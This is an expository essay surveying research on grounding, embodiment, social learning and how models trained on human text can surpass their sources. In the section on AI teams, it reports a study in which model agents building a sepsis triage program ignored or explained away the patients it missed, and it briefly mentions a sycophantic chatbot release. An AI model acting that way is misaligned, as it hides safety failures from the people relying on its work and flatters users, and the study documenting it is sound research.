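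The image-trained version did better in six of the seven pairs, although the test contained no images. But when the researchers simply asked whether a cat is an animal, the two versions did about equally well in most pairs. Their internal arrangements of concepts were also nearly the same, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.99. Qin and colleagues conclude that image training helped the models use knowledge they already had. The images may not account for all of the improvement, since such training often includes practice at answering questions about scenes.

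Models also learn categories well from text, so a large change was unlikely. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) trained small language models on 100 million words, starting some of them with word representations based on images. These representations raised scores on the properties of familiar things by 1.4 points and on the properties of invented things by 3.7. The gain for invented things almost disappeared when the questions included distracting material. These results fit the mixed effects of image training on word ratings.

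Spatial training can improve a model's answers much more than its internal representation of a scene. Fu and colleagues trained a small multimodal model on spatial questions, rewarding correct answers. Its score on questions about scenes shown in several pictures rose from 46% to 77%. To test whether the model had combined the pictures into one scene, they used a probe, a small network used to read information from a model's internal activity. The probe correctly placed 11% of the points from the other pictures relative to the first camera before the model was trained, and 16% afterwards.

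The probe might have missed a scene stored in some other form, but the model's answers support the same conclusion. When asked how the camera had moved between two views, the model was right only 57% of the time, and whenever it was wrong, it placed the camera on the mirror-image side.

Fu and colleagues then trained the model to store the 3D position of everything in the pictures, and to update those positions whenever its reasoning moved to a new viewpoint. The probe could now place 65% of the points. The model averaged 73% on four spatial tests, compared with 65% for the version rewarded only for answers. Replacing the updated positions with the original ones changed 9% of its answers, while a random disturbance of the same size changed under 2%, so the model was using the stored scene. Training that directly targets a representation can therefore change it. The targets came from pictures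 with known camera positions, and the model never moved through a room.

Practice in a simulator also transfers to real photos. Liu and colleagues trained an open model with 8 billion weights on simulated homes, which raised its score from 47% to 76% in those homes and from 43% to 60% on real photos. But on real photos it got worse at counting nearby objects and at judging what would be hidden, so it had not become better at imagining space in general.

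Training a model on robot actions often damages what it already knew. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) compared models before and after such training and found that their internal representations had become less varied and that they had lost knowledge about subjects absent from the robot data. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) reports that slightly rewording the instructions made two well-known robot models succeed less often.

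In *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026), robot models that continued to train on images and text generally did better on tasks requiring everyday knowledge, while further training on robot tasks sometimes made them worse, for example on colors. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) recommends mixing image captions into the training data. *Actions as Language* writes the robot's movements as ordinary sentences, so that the robot data resemble the earlier training data. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) merges the weights of models to restore abilities lost in robot training.

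The cause is probably narrow data, since training any network on a few kinds of object on a few tables will make it forget about other things. So these results do not refute the argument from embodiment, which predicts that a robot should understand words like "heavy" and "slippery" better after it has lifted things. Testing this prediction would require robot data that include forces as well as pictures.

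### Learning from a child's camera

A head camera on a small child records roughly what a human learner sees. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues reported in *Science* that a network could learn to connect words with objects from one child's recordings. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) gives the details. The child was between 6 and 25 months old, and the recordings provided 600,285 frames and 37,500 utterances addressed to the child. The network learned to give similar representations to a frame and the words spoken at that moment. It was tested on choosing the picture that matched a word. It did relatively poorly when the objects appeared on a plain white background, which suggests that it had partly learned their usual surroundings.

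*On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025) extended the work to three children and about seven times as much data. A remaining objection was that the networks went through the shuffled recordings hundreds of times, while a child lives through each day once. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a single pass through recordings in their original order, with a store of earlier moments to revisit. Its results came much closer to those from shuffled training than earlier attempts had.

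Models have had less success learning how the physical world behaves from such video. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) describes a model trained only on 868 hours of children's recordings, about three months of waking life. Without labeled examples, it competed on many visual tasks with leading models that had trained on them. But *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) cites an earlier study in which a model trained on child-view video had limited success on IntPhys 2. This test checks a model's physical expectations by comparing possible events with impossible ones, such as an object vanishing, and is hard to pass just by recognizing familiar scenes.

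The networks in these studies had no bodies, but the children whose experience was recorded turned their heads toward things and picked them up, and adults often named what a child was already looking at. A network that learns from the recording is like Held and Hein's passenger kitten, in that another's movements determine what it sees. It can learn what many words refer to without exploring, because the child has already explored.

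### Ma and Narayanan's argument

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that an intelligent agent needs contact with something outside its symbols, though not necessarily with the physical world. They define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world, and intelligence as having four abilities.

1. Prediction needs no grounding, since language models predict text well without it.
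2. Motivation requires a way to tell better situations from worse ones, which has to come from outside the symbols.
3. Understanding causes requires acting in an environment that responds consistently.
4. Learning from experience requires both a standard of success and an environment to try things in.

A digital environment can supply all of this, so they conclude that intelligence needs grounding but no body.

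Their conclusion depends heavily on how they define intelligence. They grant that physical intuition may require a body but say that intelligence does not require physical intuition. Anyone who considers physical intuition part of intelligence has no reason to accept this reply. The narrower conclusion that a system can pursue goals and learn from results without a body is much safer, and the scores in software environments support it.

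The premise about causes is too strong. Lampinen and colleagues' learner used recordings to learn a strategy for experimenting, and it needed to act only when it faced a new system. The premise about motivation has the same weakness as Coelho Mollo and Millière's appeal to human feedback. Ma and Narayanan count human ratings of a model's answers as grounding, but raters can be wrong.

The main example is an agent on the internet that can write files and run code. If told to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline, it might sell code fixes, track which work pays best and do more of it. A cooperative person transfers the money and gets the agent past checks for bots, but contributes no ideas. This person in effect lends the agent a body, which hardly matters when the job is selling code. If the job were to fix a leaking tap by giving the person instructions, one of them would have to know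 how hard you can turn a fitting before it cracks.

Ma and Narayanan also concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first from embodied systems, because rich digital environments are hard to build. In the 2026 scores, leading models are much further along in software than with robot arms, which suggests the opposite.

### What LeCun and Li want instead

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford have both founded companies to build world models because they think learning from text is not enough. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) quotes an essay in which Li writes that language models learn the statistical structure of text, while world models learn "the statistical structure of space and time", including how light falls on a surface and how objects respond to force. Li has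 called language models "wordsmiths in the dark" and compared them to a student who has only read about a foreign country. Her company's model, Marble, creates a complete 3D space at the start, so the room behind the user stays the same when they turn around.

LeCun wants a model that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", whether or not those actions take place in physical space. According to Mint, he considers the focus on real spaces a distraction, since many AI systems will have to navigate legal documents or a company's personnel system. His view is therefore closer to Ma and Narayanan's than to the view that intelligence requires a body. He also wants predictions that skip unnecessary detail, as V-JEPA's do. A person deciding whether to take an umbrella, for example, doesn't picture every second of the day.

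A FlowBench result supports LeCun's point about detail. When Liu and colleagues had a model generate a picture of the outcome before answering, its accuracy fell from 73% to 51% because the pictures lost details that the questions were about. A better image generator might not have this problem.

Others argue that language models already contain world models. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training a large language model amounts to learning one. Zhu explains that this could work because, when a text describes an action and then its result, predicting the next words is practice at predicting results. Mint gives the example of a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal record of where the pieces were, and researchers could change how the model treated the game by altering that record.

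In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) wrote the rules of a new game in ordinary language and turned them into a simulator. Agents that practiced in the simulator won about 79% of their games, while language models working from text won 11%. The agents had the advantage of practice, so the comparison does not isolate the value of a world model. The written rules also contained everything needed to build the simulator. Nobody has written rules that complete for picking up a coffee mug, which the roboticist Martin Hebert gave ABC News as an example of something a chatbot can't do.

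## What taking part in a society teaches

Nobody has written complete rules for keeping a promise, and children mostly learn what promises are by making and breaking them. Suppose a four-year-old promises to tidy up after one more cartoon, then wanders off when it ends. Her father says "but you promised" while the toys are still on the floor. Her brother is furious because he had planned to build his train track there. The next evening she has to tidy up before the cartoon. A few years later she knows that a broken leg is a good excuse for not keeping a promise, that forgetting is a poor one, and that "we must have you over sometime" is not a promise.

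She had several things that a reader of family stories lacks. The correction came while she could still connect it with what she had done. She and her father were looking at the same toys, so she knew what he was talking about. Her brother had relied on her word, and she lost something by breaking it. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), the psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues think that cooperating, reading other people's intentions and learning from them make human thinking distinctive. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) argues that people get most of their knowledge and skills, and even most of their goals, through social learning.

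Text covers promises unusually well. Novels, court rulings and advice columns are full of promises that people kept, broke or regretted, and a model trains on more of these examples than any person could witness. It can explain which excuses people accept and how a promise differs from a prediction. But it lacks the experience of having someone wait for it to keep a promise.

### Rules and the people who enforce them

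Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) describes a pupil who has learned to count up in twos. He counts correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012, and thinks he is going on in the same way. The earlier numbers fit his rule as well as they fit the teacher's. On a common reading of Wittgenstein, the pupil is wrong because he departs from a shared practice, in which other people count differently and correct anyone who doesn't. Without such a practice, a person could not tell following a rule from merely thinking that they were following it.

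A language model is a little like the pupil. It learns from a finite number of examples, and the training penalty corrects its predictions. But the penalty pushes the model toward whatever people write, not toward the rule, as a teacher's corrections would. If a writer misspells "receive", a model that expected the correct spelling is penalized.

Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, builds on Wittgenstein's picture of language and concludes that models have no grounding problem to solve. He thinks the problem arises only if words get their meaning by corresponding to things. If they instead get it from a community's norms for using them, a learner only has to work out those norms, and a model can infer them from the patterns they leave in text. He adds to the octopus story two islanders, C and D, who are experts at fending off bears with sticks and talk about nothing else.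 An octopus that listened to them for long enough could tell A what to do, so the original octopus needed different conversations rather than a different kind of input.

The success of language models since 2020 supports him on this. He also argues that neural networks have no inner symbols that would need grounding, but grants that new findings about how these networks work could overturn this second argument.

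However, inferring a community's norms is different from being subject to them. An anthropologist can learn exactly what counts as a binding oath in a village without being able to swear one there. Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, also thinks that the community of users grounds language, but emphasizes taking part. Schlangen adds in 2022 slides that even a perfectly accurate model would only match what one dataset happens to encode. The difference between knowing norms and being subject to them hardly matters for a word like "dog", but it matters for "promise", because saying "I promise" works only if other people can hold the speaker to it.

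### Models as cultural technologies

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik and her coauthors doubt that AI models could be members of society at all. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares them to writing, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what others have found out. A market price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, although none of them knows all of it. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers. People and other animals also act on a changing world, revise their ideas about it and set themselves new goals, and there would be nothing worth passing on if they didn't.

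Farrell and colleagues accept that a machine could do this in principle, but in March 2025 they thought such machines were very far off and that making models larger would not produce them. A later essay, *AI as Social Technology*, says that treating large models as if they were developing into self-motivated agents is a category error. Floridi and colleagues call models' reliance on what people have grounded "epistemic parasitism", and say that models can only subtract from that grounding, by hallucinating.

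The comparison with libraries and markets explains why models tend to be most accurate on subjects that people write about often. The comparison fits models trained only on text and human ratings better than those also trained on tasks with checkable answers. Gopnik's group has tested the idea directly by looking for problems that a system could not solve just by passing on what people have already said.

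### Plant pots and light-up machines

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, asked people how they would hold a hot cup of coffee without a mug sleeve. They could choose a coffee lid, which goes with the sleeve but wouldn't help; a plant pot, which would help; or a succulent. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object in 85% of such problems, and adults in 96%. The models of the time did much worse and tended to choose things like the lid. They did almost as well as people when asked only which object went best with the sleeve.

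GPT-4 later scored 76% on the problems that called for a new use, according to Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*. They point out that its score was closer to the children's than the children's was to the adults', and nobody had concluded that children can't innovate. They then wrote 20 new problems, each with a second tempting but useless object. GPT-4o scored about 12 points below a group of 100 British adults when it had to answer immediately. When it first assessed each object in writing, it scored 85%, within a point of the adults. About two-thirds of the adults said they had solved the problems by visualizing, so the model may have reached the same answers in a different way. The problems also called for only fairly modest innovation, such as choosing a saucepan from a list to replace a hammer.

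The group's other test uses a machine that lights up when certain blocks are on it. Sometimes any one of these blocks is enough, and sometimes it takes a combination. Four-year-olds worked this out by playing with the machine. Models struggled even when Yiu and colleagues described to them what the children had done and seen.

*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which models had to find the rule for which blocks activated a machine. They reliably found it when any one block was enough, but failed when the machine needed a combination. Adults have the same bias, while young children explore with a more open mind. Models seem to have inherited the bias, since adults write nearly all the text that models learn from. But the combination rule takes more tests to establish, so a model that was bad at experimenting would show the same pattern even without the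 bias.

*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a version with four objects, where the solver could try any combination and decide when to stop. The table shows how often each solver identified both the right objects and the right rule.

| Solver | Combination needed | Any one enough |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
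| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both rules. When it solved the harder one, it used about 10 tests, compared with 11 for the adults who solved it. The 24 trials were six puzzles repeated four times, so the size of its lead is uncertain. Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models generally score below the top human participants on the harder rule, but they define that group as people who got everything right, so no model could have scored higher. The weaker models still fail the task, but it no longer separates people from models in general.

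In the same study, some adults explored freely, others only watched an explorer's tests, and a third group proposed their own tests but were shown the results of an explorer's tests instead. When the machine required a combination of objects, 69% of the explorers named the right ones, compared with 45% of the watchers and 12% of the third group. The mismatch may simply have confused the third group. Still, the explorers' lead over the watchers suggests that people learn more from a result when it answers a question they have just asked. A model trained on transcripts, like the watchers, sees only the results of tests that others chose.

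### Ratings, conversations and memory

Human feedback corrects a model, but the correction comes late and secondhand. If a model in training drafts an apology to a neighbor about a broken fence, the rater who judges it has no real neighbor to face, and because the apology is never sent, no one finds out whether it works.

A conversation with a user comes closer to what the four-year-old had. The user can write "no, the fence was his" right after the mistake, and both sides can work on the same letter. Chai and Railton describe assistants in smart glasses that receive the wearer's view, give instructions and adjust them after the wearer acts. This comes fairly close to two people attending to the same thing. But a user's correction normally doesn't change the model's weights, so the next user may have to make it again.

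Users can rely more on a chatbot that remembers earlier sessions. A chatbot without memory may write "I'll remember that", probably because people so often do, but it can't keep the promise. A chatbot with memory can, and users can start to plan around it. In many systems, though, the memory is a set of notes that the software adds to later prompts, which is more like keeping a diary than like the way a child changes when they learn not to break promises.

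These arrangements mostly leave out sanctions. If an airline's chatbot wrongly promises a refund, either the airline or the passenger bears the cost. The developer may retrain the model, which changes what it does next time, but the model had no standing with the passenger to lose. Freire and colleagues call a system an "agentic tool" if it pursues goals with some independence but has no moral responsibility. This is close to Bakshi's idea of an instrument.

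It is also easier to train an AI system to be agreeable than to be answerable to others. Chai and Railton mention a version of ChatGPT that became increasingly sycophantic after a change apparently meant to make it more supportive, and that OpenAI then withdrew. They think that feedback from interactions could make AI systems safer, but only if the systems can recognize harm to others and their rewards take that harm into account.

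### Conventions between models

Some researchers hope that AI systems could gain new abilities by interacting with one another. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) points out that human knowledge builds up over generations because people teach and copy one another accurately. Social life also keeps creating new problems. For example, when one village builds a faster boat, its rivals have to build a better one. The paper proposes that AI could improve in a similar way. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) describes a first step, in which agents learn to imitate others' behavior in real time. Whether a population of such agents would become steadily more capable was still an open question.

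Groups of language models can at least form conventions. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a model meet in random pairs. Each copy chose a letter from a list of ten, gaining points if the two choices matched and losing points if they didn't. It saw only its own last five rounds, and the prompt did not mention a larger group. The whole group still settled on one letter with each of the four models they tried, and groups of 200 did so too.

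The agreement follows largely from the set-up. In one case that Ashery and colleagues examined closely, copies that had succeeded in their first round repeated their letter 99% of the time, and copies that had failed switched 97% of the time. Players in a simple mathematical model of such a game, without language, also reach agreement.

Groups favored some letters even when single copies, asked for a first choice, showed no preference. Ashery and colleagues traced this to how the copies reacted to past rounds. After two failed rounds involving M and Q, copies chose M 85% of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, they chose Q only 45% of the time. The copies therefore had a bias that their first choices did not reveal. The results also held for models without fine-tuning, so human feedback is probably not the cause.

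These conventions are a small counterexample to the claim that models can only lose what people have grounded and never add to it, since no person chose the letters. But the letters don't stand for anything, and the prompt asked each copy to predict a player's next move, so the copies were technically forecasting a game rather than playing it.

### Responsibility in teams of models

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied tasks that, unlike agreeing on a letter, required someone to take responsibility. They gave each task either to a single agent or to a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or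 below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

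The transcripts of the sepsis task suggest a reason. Even with nine agents, a team was less likely than a single agent to run the finished program on real data and notice that it was missing patients. Teams were also less likely to fix the problem once an agent had noticed it. Some agents ignored it, explained it away or left it to others. Averaged over the models, single agents caught a 24-point larger share of cases than teams, but the difference shrank to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the problem and tried to fix it.

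That adjustment shows only a correlation. The model that labeled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support each label with a quotation. On the news task, these behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

The most reliable remedy was to give one programmer the authority to fix anything in the system and have the manager write a document of safety requirements. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, adding an independent ethics lead had a similar effect on teams running Opus 4.1. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety. First-aid courses similarly teach people to point at one person and tell them to call an ambulance, because people in a crowd tend to assume that somebody else will.

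Srinivasan and colleagues connect their results to research on human bystanders and to the *Challenger* disaster. Models could have learned to stick to their own jobs from the writing of people in organizations, who mostly do the same. But the set-up would encourage this anyway, because each programmer received one part of the program and could not message the others. A programmer who finished early might also have had no complete program to test. In addition, developers train models to follow instructions closely.

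Neither explanation seems sufficient. The five models worked under the same arrangements and presumably learned from similar human writing, yet the gap on the sepsis task ranged from 1 to 59 points. Some of the weaker models may have had smaller gaps because they caught fewer cases to begin with. Explicitly telling every programmer to fix any safety problem they saw, whoever's part it came from, did not work, which slightly favors inheritance. A cleaner test would be to remove writing about offices and crowds from a model's training data and put the model in the same teams, though this would be expensive for any model good enough to write the software.

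## How a model trained on human data can exceed its sources

A model that perfectly imitates the people it learned from can't do better than the best of them. Suppose three advisers answer the same questions and are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time. A perfect imitator gives each one's answer a third of the time, so it is right 70% of the time, less often than the best adviser. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that this limit holds for any number of advisers, because the imitator's score is the average of theirs and so can't exceed the highest.

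The proof is correct, but it assumes that the model reproduces mistakes as often as people make them, and that every adviser is equally likely to answer every question. It also assumes that the model learns only from the advisers.

### Errors that cancel

A model can always give the most common answer instead of giving each answer as often as people do. This amounts to a vote. If five advisers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time:

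10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

The terms are the chances that exactly three, four or five of them are right. If all five rely on the same mistaken concept, they make the same error and voting cannot correct it. For example, a poll of doctors in 1800 would have recommended bloodletting. Voting can also reduce accuracy. If each adviser has only a 30% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, the majority is right about 16% of the time.

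Language models have a setting called temperature, and lowering it makes their output more like the result of a vote. At temperature T, the model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a chess model gives the best move a probability of 40% and two bad moves 30% each. It plays the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1, about 90% of the time at 0.1, and almost always near zero.

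Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained small models on records of online chess games. The models saw only the written moves, not the rules or a picture of the board. One model learned from players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The researchers then rated each model over 300 games against a chess program. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone whose games they had seen. At a temperature of 1, they did not exceed their sources.

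The third model did not exceed its sources at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player who blunders more, but that the gap between 1500 and 2000 involves more than blunders. The stronger players' moves also varied less in positions that came up often, which left less for a vote to correct. This explanation is tentative because there were only three groups of players, but it fits the theory, since better players presumably have fewer random lapses and more misunderstandings in common.

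Most chess positions after the first 15 or so moves occur only once in the records, so the model usually can't take a literal vote among players' moves. It has to recognize that different positions call for similar moves. Even so, Zhang and colleagues say their result shows only the removal of errors and gives no evidence that a model can find solutions no expert could have devised.

### Joining what different people know

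Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can also benefit from people knowing different things. Suppose three advisers each know a different one of three subjects. Each is always right on that subject and guesses among four answers on the other two. If the questions are spread evenly, each adviser is right half the time. On any question, the expert picks the correct answer and the other two each pick it a quarter of the time, so it gets 50% of the answers on average, while each wrong answer gets about 17%. A model that always picks the most common answer is therefore right every time.

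This works because the guessers pick different answers. If they shared a misconception, they would outvote the expert two to one. In practice, though, cardiologists write much of the text about hearts, and engineers much of the text about bridges. Even a model that only imitated both groups faithfully would know more overall than any single cardiologist or engineer.

A model might also draw a conclusion that none of its sources drew. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil made blood less viscous, while others reported unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold. The two groups of papers hardly cited each other. Swanson combined their findings and proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found that it helped some patients.

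No one can read all of the medical literature, so there are probably many more such pairs. A model trained on both halves of a pair will not necessarily connect them, but it can consider far more pairs than Swanson could. Most plausible connections are false, however. Swanson could infer from the papers that fish oil might work, but only a trial could show whether it did.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

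A program can run many trials of a board game quickly. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero, its 2017 successor, used no human games. It started with the rules and random moves, and went on to win 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee. AlphaZero then used the same method for chess and shogi as well as Go.

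The method is a loop. A neural network takes a position as input, suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A search program uses these suggestions to look ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. The program plays that move and continues until the rules decide a winner. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search chose and the side that won. The improved network makes the next search better.

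The network still learns by imitation, so the skill of the player it imitates sets a ceiling in every round of the loop. But that player is slightly better than the network, so the ceiling rises each time. When the network overrates a position and loses, the final result of the game corrects its estimate.

Language models can't start from random moves in the same way, because random typing would practically never produce a proof. They begin with human text, as AlphaGo began with human games, and then practice on problems with checkable answers. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe a common version of this training, which scores each attempt against a group of attempts at the same problem:

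A = (r − r̄) / s

Here r is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ is the group's average and s is its standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are correct, each of them scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. (In practice, the formula adds a tiny number to s to avoid dividing by zero.)

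A model that learns Go by playing against itself always has something to learn from, because even a game between two very weak players has a winner. Its opponent also improves at the same rate as it does. In theorem proving, the difficulty of a problem doesn't adjust to the model's skill, so a beginner working on hard theorems may never find a proof to learn from.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, want to extend this kind of learning beyond games. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human data is running out as a source of progress and cannot contain discoveries that people have yet to make. They propose agents that learn over long periods from the results of their own actions. Silver and Sutton would base rewards on the results of an answer rather than on a rater's opinion of it. For example, an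 agent would be rewarded for a cake recipe when someone eats the cake and likes it.

This would correct errors that raters share, and it would add some of the knowledge that comes from having a body, since the person eating the cake can taste it. But it is much slower than learning Go. A program can play millions of games against itself, while each cake takes an hour to make and requires a kitchen. People would also still have to choose what to measure. An agent rewarded according to a step counter learns what increases the step count, which only partly overlaps with what improves health.

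### Whether training adds abilities

AlphaZero clearly learned things that were not in human games. It is less clear whether reinforcement learning lets language models learn things that are not in human text. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that it mostly makes a model better at finding answers it could already produce.

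They measured this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. The next table uses two invented problems to show how training could raise pass@1 but lower pass@256. Its first two columns give the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

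| Model | Problem A | Problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when they had one attempt, but the original models solved more when they had tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The original model's successes were mostly not lucky guesses. The researchers read its correct answers to 25 very hard problems and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The original models also assigned high probabilities to the trained models' solutions.

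Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that a few token choices can account for most of the difference in performance between an original model and its trained version. The original model solved 10.0% of a set of competition problems on the first attempt, and the trained version solved 19.3%. They then had the original model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. They did this at about 4% of positions, and the score rose to 18.4%. Just making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained one did, raised its score from 10.0% to 13.2%.

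The result for "Alright" is good evidence that the original model had abilities it wasn't using. The 4% result is weaker evidence than it looks. A club player who let a grandmaster choose two moves in every fifty would also play much better, but that wouldn't show that the club player already knew those moves. The substitutions also made the answers almost twice as long, so they changed much of what the original model went on to write.

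In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled what a small model knew before the loop began. They invented arithmetic problems in which symbols stood for numbers, and taught models to work forward from the start, backward from the result, or both. Each method suited one kind of problem. Models that had learned only one method leveled off at about 50% to 60% on harder problems. A model that had learned both reached at least 95%, mainly by learning which to use, and the researchers saw no new method appear in any model.

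Other experiments have produced abilities that repeated sampling did not reveal. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that much longer training uncovered strategies the original models did not reach even with extensive sampling. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give a clear example in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted puzzles from a 2010 game about factories that sort robots, and invented a new programming language for the solutions so that the model could not have read any. On one family of puzzles, the original model solved none in 128 attempts.

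Rewarding only complete solutions taught the model nothing, because every attempt failed. Sun and colleagues therefore first gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more training steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Models trained this way still did badly on a different set of tasks when the test problems required a qualitatively new approach.

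A little outside help can have a similar effect. Cai and colleagues found that ordinary training with a checker lowered average pass@256 across five models by 0.5 percentage points. They then added a teacher model's worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what each model could solve, and trained again. Three rounds of this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the original models. The new methods came from the teacher, so the result is better evidence that a model can build on a hint than that it can find new methods alone.

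The same disagreement appears over problems that require combining skills. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on two mathematical skills separately usually could not combine them. But *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that a small model scored 36.9% on new combinations after first learning the separate skills and then practicing combining them by trial and error. It scored 10.5% after only imitating worked examples of combinations. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that practice on number puzzles carried over to solutions whose structure had not appeared in training.

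Most of these results fit together because the loop reinforces whatever sometimes works. The model can therefore learn something new only through stages that each already earn some reward. Partial credit, a teacher's hint or practice at easier problems can supply missing stages. If training rewards only correct final answers and the model never produces one, it does not improve.

The difference between sharpening old abilities and adding new ones also matters less for long tasks. Suppose a model gets each step of a 200-step task right 90% of the time. Its chance of completing the task without a mistake is less than one in a billion. If training raises its reliability to 99% per step, the chance is about 13%. The model could already do every step, but in practice it has gained the ability to do the whole task. A high pass@256 is also of little use to someone who can't tell which of the 256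 answers is right.

Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would eventually make models surpass the original models they were trained from. The models they studied had at most 32 billion weights. By late 2026, larger models trained partly by trial and error had proved theorems that no person had proved. Nobody can sample an original model enough times to find out whether it would have found the same proofs.

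### A hidden rule and a short circuit

Two papers from 2026 reach nearly opposite conclusions about whether a model can go beyond its data. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, from March, Gray (2026) tries to refute the view that transformers, the kind of network behind language models, can only interpolate, that is, predict a new case from its similarity to known ones.

Gray trained models to predict how a row of cells, each either 0 or 1, would change. At every step, a cell became 1 if it and its two neighbors contained an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Gray hid one of the eight possible three-cell patterns by never scoring the model's prediction where that pattern occurred. If the hidden pattern is 111, the right answer is 1, but the patterns most like it (110, 101 and 011) all give 0. Gray proved that a range of standard methods based on similarity must fail here.

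A small transformer could still find the answer, because it had to predict four steps in a row from its own earlier predictions. A wrong guess about 111 caused errors in neighboring cells one step later, which training did penalize. Only 8 of 80 runs succeeded at first, but 47 of 60 did after longer training on the patterns that had failed. In a related test with a wider rule, all ten models failed when they predicted only one step ahead.

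The paper's title slightly overstates the result. The models' training data left out the answer but included its consequences. Astronomers found Neptune in much the same way, by working out what unseen planet would explain the irregular orbit of Uranus. A model can go beyond its records this way, but only if the missing fact has left traces in them. Gray also says the experiment shows that a transformer can do this, but not how often large language models do.

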